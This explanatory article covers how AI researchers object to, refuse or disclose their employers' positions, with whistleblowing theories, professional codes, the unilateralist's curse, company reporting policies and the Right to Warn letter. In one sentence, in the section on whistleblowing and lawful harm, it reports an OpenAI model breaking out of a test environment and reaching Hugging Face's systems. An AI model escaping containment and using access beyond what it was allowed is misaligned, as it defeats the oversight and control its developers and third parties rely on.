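# How AI researchers dissent from and refuse the official positions of their organisations

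## Official positions and the ways staff can oppose them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that buy and regulate it, hold official views on how fast the technology should advance, who may use it and what their staff may say about its dangers. Their researchers do not always agree. Some argue against a policy in meetings, while others decline a particular project, resign, or take what they know to a regulator or a newspaper. Such dissent is older than AI. In July 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, petitioned President Truman to restrain its use against Japan. The disputes of 2026 centred on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

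An official position is a view or policy that an organisation's leadership has adopted and expects staff to act on. A chief executive's remark becomes an official position only when budgets, assignments or rules follow from it. Dissent means stating disagreement with an official position, inside or outside the organisation. Refusal means declining particular work for reasons of conscience or safety while remaining employed.

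The best-known official positions concern the pace of development. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building its next flagship model, by at least six weeks. Within hours OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). More than two dozen people told Axios that researchers and executives at both companies disagreed over whether to keep developing the most advanced models at all, as Mint reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* (2026).

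Under Google's terms with the US defence department, the company's systems should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or to select targets autonomously without appropriate human control, according to Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the BBC.

Companies also decide what staff may tell outsiders. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as an employee. It also reports that Anthropic told staff to share information with them, except in certain categories it thought likely to leak, such as model architectures (the internal designs of the systems). *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They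 Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a much broader rule in some British contracts at Google DeepMind, a lifetime ban on criticising the company.

### What stands behind a position

A company's leadership decides who works there and what they work on. UA.News reports that when Anthropic postponed its training run, it had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 others. Those engineers had not dissented, but leadership can use the same authority to take a critic off a project.

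Stock adds to the pressure because much of a researcher's pay vests, or becomes theirs, in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. OpenAI at one time put even vested stock at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, risked nearly $2 million of it in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage.

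Experiments on the largest models need more specialised computer chips than any individual could pay for. A manager can therefore end a line of research without forbidding it, by giving its chips to another team.

Staff who want to show outsiders that a system is dangerous usually need confidential company information as evidence. The company can then punish them for how they handled it, without mentioning the warning. OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, while one of the three said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interest, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

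A state can put these same pressures on its own employees. It can also grant or withdraw the security clearances that researchers need to see classified work, and prosecute people who reveal secrets. Its contracts affect researchers in private companies too. Glavcom reports that Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle and Nvidia agreed in 2026 to supply AI for classified military settings. Because the work is classified, most of their employees cannot check whether the military respects the agreed terms. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left Google DeepMind that October, doubted that even Google could control what happened to its technology inside classified systems.

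Governments can also restrict a whole company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees, including some researchers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow its technology in autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge found the blacklisting unlawful in August. This article appeared on a small news site, and its claim deserves less confidence than the account of the licensing episode.

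### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of how people respond when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change the organisation, which he called voice. A customer who buys elsewhere uses exit, as does an employee who quits. From exit alone, management learns little more than that someone has left. People who use voice make more effort and risk punishment, but they also explain what has gone wrong.

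Easy exit often disciplines an organisation, but Hirschman concluded that it can also weaken voice, because the most critical members leave first. His example was the Nigerian railway, which went on performing badly although lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and they were the people who would have complained loudest if they had had no alternative. Public money covered the lost revenue, so losing their custom did the railway little harm.

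The same could happen at an AI company. If the researchers who worry most about safety are the first to resign, and the company can replace them, each departure leaves a staff less likely to object to the next decision. How far this happens is an empirical question, because a researcher who resigns and publicly explains why is using both exit and voice.

Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes members hesitate before leaving and so gives voice time to take effect. It helps only while they could still leave, because management has little reason to listen to people who will stay whatever it does. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a political scientist's reassessment written after the book's fiftieth anniversary, gives more weight to members whose exit is constrained, since they have reason to act together and to tell leaders where they have gone too far. On this view, leaders respond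 when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. Researchers with a large block of unvested stock are plausibly in that middle range, because they can leave but would forfeit the stock.

Hirschman also noticed that leaving an organisation helps a person less when its output affects everyone. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. He thought this helped keep some American officials in their posts too long during the Vietnam War, because they believed their presence became more necessary as the policy got worse. Similarly, a researcher who expects AI to endanger the public can end her part in the work by resigning, but she remains as exposed to the result as before.

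### Whistleblowing and harm that is still lawful

Whistleblowing is one form of voice. *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, provides the usual scholarly definition, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to act. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice herself. She decides whether the activity is wrongful and then whether to report it, and the organisation decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish her.

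Near and Miceli used the sociologist Max Weber's idea of legitimacy to narrow this definition, in which the word "immoral" could otherwise cover almost any objection of conscience. An action is legitimate when members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to take it. Someone who tries to change a legitimate action that she dislikes is engaged in another form of dissidence. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) calls this protest, and divides it into organisational protest, made inside the organisation, and public protest, made outside it.

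Much AI dissent is protest rather than whistleblowing. Suppose an engineer finds that her company told a regulator it had run a safety test when it hadn't. She has evidence that the company has already done wrong, and telling the regulator is whistleblowing by any definition. Her colleague believes the company should not train its next model until it can control the present one. The training is lawful, the leadership has the authority to order it, and the harm he fears may never come. His evidence is a forecast that competent people disagree about. Near and Miceli expected observers to call an activity wrongful more readily when the evidence is unambiguous.

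The law mostly follows the same distinction. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter which complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether existing American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

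AI companies publish principles and safety commitments, and breaches of these are a middle case. Near and Miceli thought that members more readily judge an action wrongful when it conflicts with the organisation's stated values. A researcher who shows that the company has broken its own published promise has a better claim to be reporting something illegitimate than one who thinks the promise was too weak. For AI it therefore makes sense to define whistleblowing a little more broadly, to mean that a current or former member reports danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. A general complaint that the company is on the wrong course is still dissent.

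### The forms of opposition

Staff can oppose a position in seven main ways, which differ in how public they are and in what staff withhold from the employer.

| Form | Who acts | Who hears | What is withheld | What is risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | One employee or a team | Managers, a safety committee, the board | Agreement; the work continues | Standing, promotion, choice of projects |
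| Refusal | An employee or team that stays in post | The manager who assigned the work | Labour on one task or project | Reassignment, poor reviews, dismissal |
| Resignation | An individual, sometimes several together | Management; the public, if the leaver explains | All future labour | Salary, unvested shares, influence inside |
| Disclosure | A current or former member | A regulator, legislator, journalist or internal investigator | Silence about specific facts | Dismissal, a lawsuit, prosecution over state secrets |
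| Open letter | Many people, often from several companies | The public, legislators, leaders, undecided colleagues | Public assent | Standing and job, mainly for those who sign by name |
| Threatened mass departure | A large share of the staff | The board and investors | Nothing at first; all future labour if the demand fails | Jobs and shares, and perhaps the company itself |
| Strike or union | An organised group of workers | Management, and labour authorities where the law involves them | Labour, collectively and for a time; a union may only bargain | Pay, and dismissal where legal protection is weak |

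Refusal falls between Hirschman's categories of voice and exit. A person who refuses stays in the organisation, as with voice, but withdraws part of their labour, as with exit. A silent refusal still has an effect if nobody else can do the task, but almost none if a colleague quickly takes it over.

People often move from one form of dissent to another. Kirsch has said that in September 2026 he challenged Google DeepMind's clause banning criticism in a formal protected disclosure, which the law forbids an employer to punish, and that nothing changed. He resigned in October over military work and published the clause on 21 October, IBTimes UK reports. This resembles the cycle Near and Miceli described, in which a person complains internally and goes public when no suitable action follows.

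The risks in the last column may matter less to the decision than they appear to. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents put effectiveness among the two most important motives for reporting wrongdoing, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. The respondents were describing their own motives, decades before the present AI companies existed, but the result suggests that a company can discourage objections simply by never acting on them.

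### Why researchers have unusual bargaining power

Near and Miceli also expected an organisation to punish a whistleblower more readily when it depends little on that person. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, depends heavily on its researchers. Few people have done such work, and some of what they know is unpublished. Rival companies want to hire them, so an employer can lose a skill to a competitor when a researcher leaves. Researchers can therefore credibly threaten to leave, which most employees cannot do, and Hirschman thought that voice worked best when backed by such a threat.

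A senior scientist has more of this advantage than a contractor whom the company can replace within a month. Courts can also restrict a move to a rival. After xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused a former engineer of keeping confidential information, it won an order in September 2025 that temporarily barred the engineer from working on AI with OpenAI or communicating with it about AI, according to the law firm Bennett Jones in *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI* (2025).

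Changing employers may not solve the problem, since rivals often hold the same position. An engineer who leaves Google over classified military work will find that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have also agreed to do it. Foreign researchers whose visas depend on their employer can also have to leave the country if they lose their job. Researchers' skills may not stay scarce, either. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that managed this would have less to fear from a walkout.

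## When refusal or disclosure is justified

A researcher whose departure could disrupt a project still has to decide whether she should oppose it. Philosophers developed most of their theories about when opposition is justified from cases such as faulty cars and rockets, where engineers had evidence of a specific defect. AI researchers more often face a lawful product and an uncertain danger, and the theories are less conclusive in those cases.

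An invented case shows how refusal and disclosure differ. Joan works at a frontier developer that will release a new model in three weeks. She and 19 colleagues have seen confidential test results. The model found ways to break into the software that controls water treatment plants, and some testers got past the safeguards against using it for such attacks. Joan believes the release is dangerous. Her managers have read the same results and disagree, because the testers were experts whom few attackers could match, and because plant operators could use the model to find and repair the flaws first. No law forbids the release. Until the release, Joan's job is to make the model cheaper to run. She could refuse that work, or disclose the test results to a government body or a newspaper.

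### De George's conditions

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) observes that people often think whistleblowing needs a justification. One reason is that it usually breaks a promise to keep the employer's information private. It can also hurt colleagues who did nothing wrong.

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test for when an employee may go outside the firm. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* lists his conditions. The firm must have a product or policy that will seriously harm employees or the public. The employee must have reported the threat to her immediate supervisor and made her moral concern known. If the supervisor does nothing effective, the employee must exhaust the firm's internal procedures, usually by taking the matter up through management.

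De George thought disclosure became a duty only if two further conditions held. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger. She must also have good reason to believe that going public will bring the necessary change, and the chance of success must be worth the risk she runs.

Joan has trouble with De George's first condition because she cannot show that the release *will* do serious harm. Almost no warning about a new AI model could meet the condition if it requires near-certainty, but almost every warning could if a mere possibility is enough. The sensible reading is that a lower probability suffices when the possible harm is greater, but Joan and her managers disagree about how probable the harm is.

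Joan has reported her concern, and her managers have answered it. TU Delft, a Dutch university, teaches a version of the conditions in which the whistleblower must have concluded that her superior "will do nothing effective". That describes a supervisor who ignores a complaint better than one who considers it and disagrees. Joan should still appeal to senior management and the board, although an appeal that takes two months won't help when the release is three weeks away.

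If those appeals fail, De George's account probably permits her to disclose but doesn't require it. Her documents would convince an impartial observer that the safeguards sometimes failed, but not that an attack is likely, since competent people have read them and think otherwise. She may also doubt that a government body could stop a lawful release.

### Davis's complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's theory does not fit the people it should describe. The theory treats disclosure as a duty to prevent harm to others, and we normally think such duties bind people who can help without sacrificing much. But whistleblowers often lose their careers. Davis called this the paradox of burden. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about whether anyone can have a duty to do something that gets people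 demoted, fired and imprisoned.

Davis also pointed out that some admired whistleblowers had no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, argued unsuccessfully against the launch in January 1986. He made his famous disclosures to a presidential commission after the seven astronauts had died. Finally, whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn of, so very few would have had a duty to disclose if that duty depended on a good chance of success.

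Davis proposed that people blow the whistle to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. Under his complicity theory, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for a legitimate organisation that she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Her beliefs must be both justified and true. The obligation does not depend on whether anyone will suffer physical harm or whether the disclosure will work. The theory also makes it less puzzling how much whistleblowers sacrifice, because we expect people to give up more to avoid doing wrong themselves than to rescue strangers.

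Defenders of De George have replied that these objections misread both his theory and the standard cases. For example, Boisjoly's evidence could still have helped protect the next crew, so there may have been harm left to prevent.

Joan's case depends on whether the release is serious wrongdoing. Managers who weigh a risk honestly and get it wrong have made a mistake, but not necessarily a moral wrong. They would do wrong if they gambled recklessly with other people's safety, or if they falsely told customers that the safeguards had passed every test. Joan would then have a much stronger case under Davis's theory, even if no attack followed.

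Joan's own role also matters under Davis's theory. She is making the model cheaper to run, so she contributes to its release. A colleague in payroll who happened to see the same results would have the same evidence but much less complicity. That difference seems odd if the aim is to protect the public, who face the same danger whoever finds out. And if complicity is the problem, Joan might solve it by stopping her work, without revealing anything. Davis's theory requires disclosure only if she would still be contributing after she stopped and stayed silent, perhaps because the company is already using what she built.

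### What professional codes ask of members

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, asks more of its members than De George does. Under the ACM's code (2018), they must report any signs of risk in a system that might result in harm. If leaders do not act, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The ACM adds that misguided reports can also do harm, so members should first assess the situation carefully.

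The code's rule on confidentiality is more useful to Joan than this general duty. Members should keep confidential information private unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own regulations or the ACM code, and even then they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". A lawful release can still breach the code, which calls for extraordinary care with the risks of machine learning systems and says that developers should not deploy a system with unpredictable future risks unless they frequently reassess it. If Joan's company had no plan to reassess its system, she could argue that her test results were evidence of a breach. She could then take them to a suitable government body, but the rule does not support giving them to a newspaper.

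The ACM sets no comparable test for refusal. It says a member's ethical judgement should be the "final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". Joan needs no documents or proof of wrongdoing to decline the work, though the ACM cannot make her employer accept her decision.

The code of the IEEE, a society of electrical and electronics engineers, is briefer. Members agree to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" and not to retaliate against people who report violations of the code. It does not specify who should receive the disclosure, how likely the danger must be, or whether the member should first complain internally. Joan could cite it to support going to a regulator immediately, while her managers could reply that she has already met the requirement because they know about the danger.

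The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, a 1999 code written with the ACM for software engineers, requires members to tell appropriate people or authorities about any actual or potential dangers they "reasonably believe" to be associated with software. Members who detect a significant violation of the code should raise it with the people involved, or go to the authorities when consulting those people is clearly impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. The code also forbids managers to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

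These codes have little force. AI researchers can work without joining either society, and employers need not follow the rules of a society their staff belong to. Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting of the 2018 code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the ACM had occasionally disciplined or expelled members under its previous code, but now preferred to talk with the people concerned. Joan can cite the codes as evidence of what her profession expects, but she cannot rely on them to save her job.

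### The unilateralist's curse

Nineteen of Joan's colleagues have the same test results, and any of them could also disclose. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this should make her more cautious. When many people can each take an action regardless of what the others think, the person who takes it tends to be the one with the most favourable opinion of it. If the action is harmful, that person is the most mistaken. As a result, such groups act too often, even if nobody in them is selfish or biased.

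Suppose that disclosing the results would do more harm than good, because attackers would learn how to defeat the safeguards. Each of the 20 insiders judges the question separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that disclosure would help. The chance that any one of them gets it right and stays silent is 0.95. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. So the chance that at least one discloses is

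1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If *N* people each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that someone acts on it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a model in which each person's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. The curse is worst when an action is only mildly harmful, because a smaller error is enough to make it look good than if it were disastrous, so people misjudge it more often.

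Now suppose that disclosure would do good, and that most of the 20 insiders would agree if asked, but they are afraid of losing their jobs. Each has only a 2% chance of speaking. The chance that anybody does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, so about two times out of three the public never hears about the danger. In this case the group speaks too seldom, and telling its members to be more cautious would make things worse.

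The obvious remedy is to consult others before acting. But by the same arithmetic, a strict rule against disclosing without colleagues' support would reduce good disclosures as well as bad ones.

| Insiders who must independently be ready to disclose | Chance of a harmful disclosure (5% each) | Chance of a beneficial disclosure (2% each) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 33% |
| Two | 26% | 6% |
| Three | 8% | 0.7% |

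Consultation does more good when it changes what people know or how frightened they are. A colleague may point out that Joan has misread a test. Joan may also become bolder when she finds that others share her fear. If consultation raised each insider's chance of making a beneficial disclosure from 2% to 10%, the chance that at least one of them disclosed would rise from 33% to 88%.

All these figures assume that the insiders' judgements are independent, meaning that one person's mistake or silence makes another's no more likely. That is rarely true in a company. If all 20 relied on the same faulty summary of the tests, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful disclosure would fall from 64% towards 5%. But Joan would then learn little by asking colleagues, because they would repeat her error. Similarly, if everyone has watched the company fire a critic, all 20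 may stay silent out of fear, and the chance of a beneficial disclosure falls from 33% towards 2%. Joan should therefore look for advisers who have examined the evidence themselves and have different reasons for their views. Ideally, one of them would work outside her team and have pay that does not depend on the release.

Consulting can be difficult, because a colleague might alert management, and describing the results to an outsider might itself be the disclosure in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person who cannot consult should imagine a vote among everyone able to take the action, and go ahead only if she expects a majority to favour it. To correct her own estimate, they suggest, Joan should ask how good disclosure would look if she turned out to be the most enthusiastic of the 20, since that is when her decision makes the difference.

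People who advise deciding by an imagined vote among everyone with the same access to the information also raise a serious objection to it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, and most of the people with clearance to read them presumably thought he should not, so he would have stayed silent if he had followed such a vote. One answer is to include the public, who had to live with the war and might well have voted the other way. An imagined vote among AI company staff needs a similar correction, because the researchers most worried about the work may have already resigned or never joined.

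*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique published on an internet forum, emphasises the original paper's admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Whether it does so now depends on the organisation. The 64% case is the better guide where staff can criticise a release freely and many of them hold dangerous information, while the 33% case is closer where the company has punished critics and tied their pay to silence.

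### Whether staff may override managers or governments

Even a researcher who is right about the danger may lack the authority to act on her judgement. Joan's managers have to weigh the risk against considerations she may not know about, such as other test results or a rival's plans. They also answer to a board, while she answers to nobody for the consequences of a leak. If every employee could reverse decisions they thought mistaken, the company could not carry out any policy, including a cautious one. For example, an engineer who thought a safety delay was causing deaths could leak the model to end it.

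The case against refusal or disclosure is stronger when an elected government has made the decision, because voters can remove a government that takes too many risks but not a researcher who defies it. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) describes the unauthorised disclosure of classified information as "political vigilantism", since the leaker crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how others use power. The same complaint can apply to a company that limits what a government may do with its product, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

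One reply is that authority over a policy does not include authority over every person's conscience. Many democracies allow conscripts to refuse to fight. The government's decision to go to war still stands, and other soldiers carry it out. This is a good defence of Joan if she stops working on the release. It does not give her a right to disclose anything, because she can keep her conscience clear by refusing the work, even if the test results stay secret.

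The case for disclosure rests more on missing information. A legislature that has never heard of the failed safeguards has not decided to accept the danger, and voters cannot judge a government's policy if it hides the relevant facts from them. Delmas therefore holds that leaking state secrets may be justified when the leaker acts within suitable constraints and exposes information that the public ought to know and deliberate about. Joan would help officials who can regulate the release to use their authority by informing them. But if they study the results and still allow the release, the argument from missing information no longer applies, at least to those officials. If she keeps leaking to force a different outcome, she is substituting her judgement for theirs.

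These replies depend on a distinction between refusing to take part and preventing others from going ahead. The distinction is usually clear. If Joan declines to make the model cheaper, her manager can give the job to someone else, but if she deletes the code, she stops everyone. It is less clear when the person refusing is hard to replace. For Bostrom and colleagues, unilateralists include people who can each spoil a project that needs everyone's cooperation. If a beneficial release required work from all 20 insiders, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, somebody would block it 64% of the time. A researcher with irreplaceable skills therefore has more reason than Joan to check her judgement with others before refusing. She still has the right to refuse, since an employer could otherwise compel its most valuable staff to do work they think is wrong.

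### Why disclosure needs a stronger case than refusal

If a researcher refuses a task and turns out to be wrong, the company loses some time and she may lose her job. The company can reassign the task the next day, and she can change her mind. If she publishes confidential results and turns out to be wrong, she cannot take them back, and people who had no say in her decision may suffer from it. She has also broken her promise of confidentiality, without which the company would not have given her the information.

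A researcher can justify refusing a task if, after careful thought, she believes the work is seriously wrong, even if she cannot persuade her managers. She should consider their reasons and give them enough notice to reassign the task. She should also refuse openly. If she pretended to cooperate but deliberately did the work badly, her managers would unknowingly rely on a damaged system, and she would be using deception to prevent its release.

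To disclose, Joan also needs evidence that someone else can examine, and she should have tried the internal routes she has time for. She then has to decide whom to tell and how much they need to know. A regulator with technical staff may need the full test results. The public could judge the company's decision knowing only that the safeguards failed, and publishing the methods that defeated them would mainly help attackers. If no regulator will listen, Joan has a better reason to approach a journalist, but still no good reason to publish the methods.

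## Raising objections inside an AI company

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, staff should normally discuss safety worries first in research, launch and policy meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who finds this uncomfortable, or thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. The line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance ask the reporter questions without learning who they are.

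Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI may report. An appendix extends protection to former employees where European Union law requires it.

### Where a report can stop at OpenAI

OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of its AI policies. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome.

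An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Joan's objection to a lawful release is one example. Compliance reviews such concerns with subject experts, but OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they can close the matter. If not, they can take it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for this and does not delay a release in the meantime.

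Joan's complaint would probably go no further than Compliance. Her managers have read the test results, so a reviewer could fairly conclude that their decision was informed, without asking whether it was a good one. She would have a better chance if they had hidden the results from the executive who approves releases. The process can uncover missing information, but it does little for employees whose managers have already heard and rejected their objections.

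The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders, compared OpenAI's policy with 13 recommendations it had made about the previous version. AIWI judged that OpenAI had met eight of them wholly or partly (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). It still found no way for someone who reports a concern to appeal or to take the case directly to the board's committee. It also warned that the promise not to retaliate might not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires, because American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will.

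OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle punishments, such as deliberately isolating a person who spoke up, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A critic who gets a bad review may therefore struggle to show that it was a punishment. The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but that wouldn't help a researcher who refused to work on a release that broke no rule.

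### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. This improves on the version Anthropic published in December 2025, which sent such complaints to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

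Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and document what it finds. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public.

Joan could use this process only if she could point to a breach. She might have a case if the company had quietly dropped a safeguard it had publicly described, but not if she only believed the release was too dangerous. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions a broader whistleblowing policy, which the company had not published when AIWI wrote in December 2025.

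She could also object while Anthropic was drafting one of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to explain why it thinks its models are safe enough to develop and release. The company asks staff to criticise each draft and sends their comments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Ordinary disagreement therefore has a path to the board, which OpenAI's policy does not guarantee, but it usually arrives there after management has decided. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway.

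### Companies with unpublished policies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI reviewed the field in January 2026. Some details come from companies' answers to a questionnaire by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, in its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies, which it said covered credible safety concerns even when nobody had broken a specific rule. xAI said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, which would leave someone in Joan's position without a formal channel. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025) records xAI's earlier explanation that the policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees".

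The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight AI companies on a list of good practices, with each item marked up to 10. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Meta scored 8 for making its policy easy to find but 0 on every item specific to AI safety, which suggests that it has a general misconduct policy that barely covers dangerous models. All eight companies scored 0 for letting a whistleblower appeal.

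These scores predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic texts. Anthropic also received full marks for several protections before it had published any policy, so the institute probably relied partly on what companies told it.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others criticised the AI industry in a June 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory who gave his name while employed at either company. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

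The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to inform governments, and none to inform the public. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements allowed staff to complain only to the companies that might be at fault. The letter therefore asked companies to accept four principles:

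1. They should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with financial benefits that a person has already earned. Otherwise those who know most about a danger may have to pay to mention it.
2. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. Some signatories feared retaliation, and a report that stays with management may reach only the people responsible for the problem.
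3. They should support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets stay protected. The signatories did not trust every company to volunteer the information.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and should avoid revealing more than necessary.

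The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, partly because the letter does not define when a process has failed. If rejecting a complaint counts as failure, any employee who loses an argument could publish confidential material. If a process fails only when nobody properly considers the complaint, Joan would get no protection, since her managers have considered hers and disagreed.

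OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline had opened that April (OpenAI, 2026), so the signatories were asking for more than the company already offered, in particular for concerns to reach people outside management's control.

Critics complained that the letter identified few failures. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in an accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories gave so little detail. Confidentiality is a reasonable defence for leaving out test results or internal decisions.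 It is a weaker defence against Platformer's other complaint, that such letters hardly describe what safe development would look like. The signatories could have proposed standards without revealing secrets.

The table compares current policies with the four principles. For Google DeepMind and xAI, it also includes what the companies told the Future of Life Institute in 2025.

| Company | 1. Freedom from bans on criticism | 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | 3. Freedom to raise concerns publicly | 4. Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort |
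|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: it dropped its exit terms of 2024, but the policy makes no general promise | Partly: Compliance decides whether the board hears; staff may go to authorities | No general right; the policy protects reports to authorities | No, except where EU law protects it |
| Anthropic | Yes for safety concerns; no specific promise about vested shares | Partly: the process covers only breaches of the scaling policy | Partly: non-disparagement terms cannot prevent it | No promise in the scaling policy |
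| Google DeepMind | Unpublished; some British contracts ban criticism for life | Unpublished; says it allows anonymous reports | Unpublished; says it protects outside disclosure | Unpublished; says it protects outside disclosure when internal channels fail |
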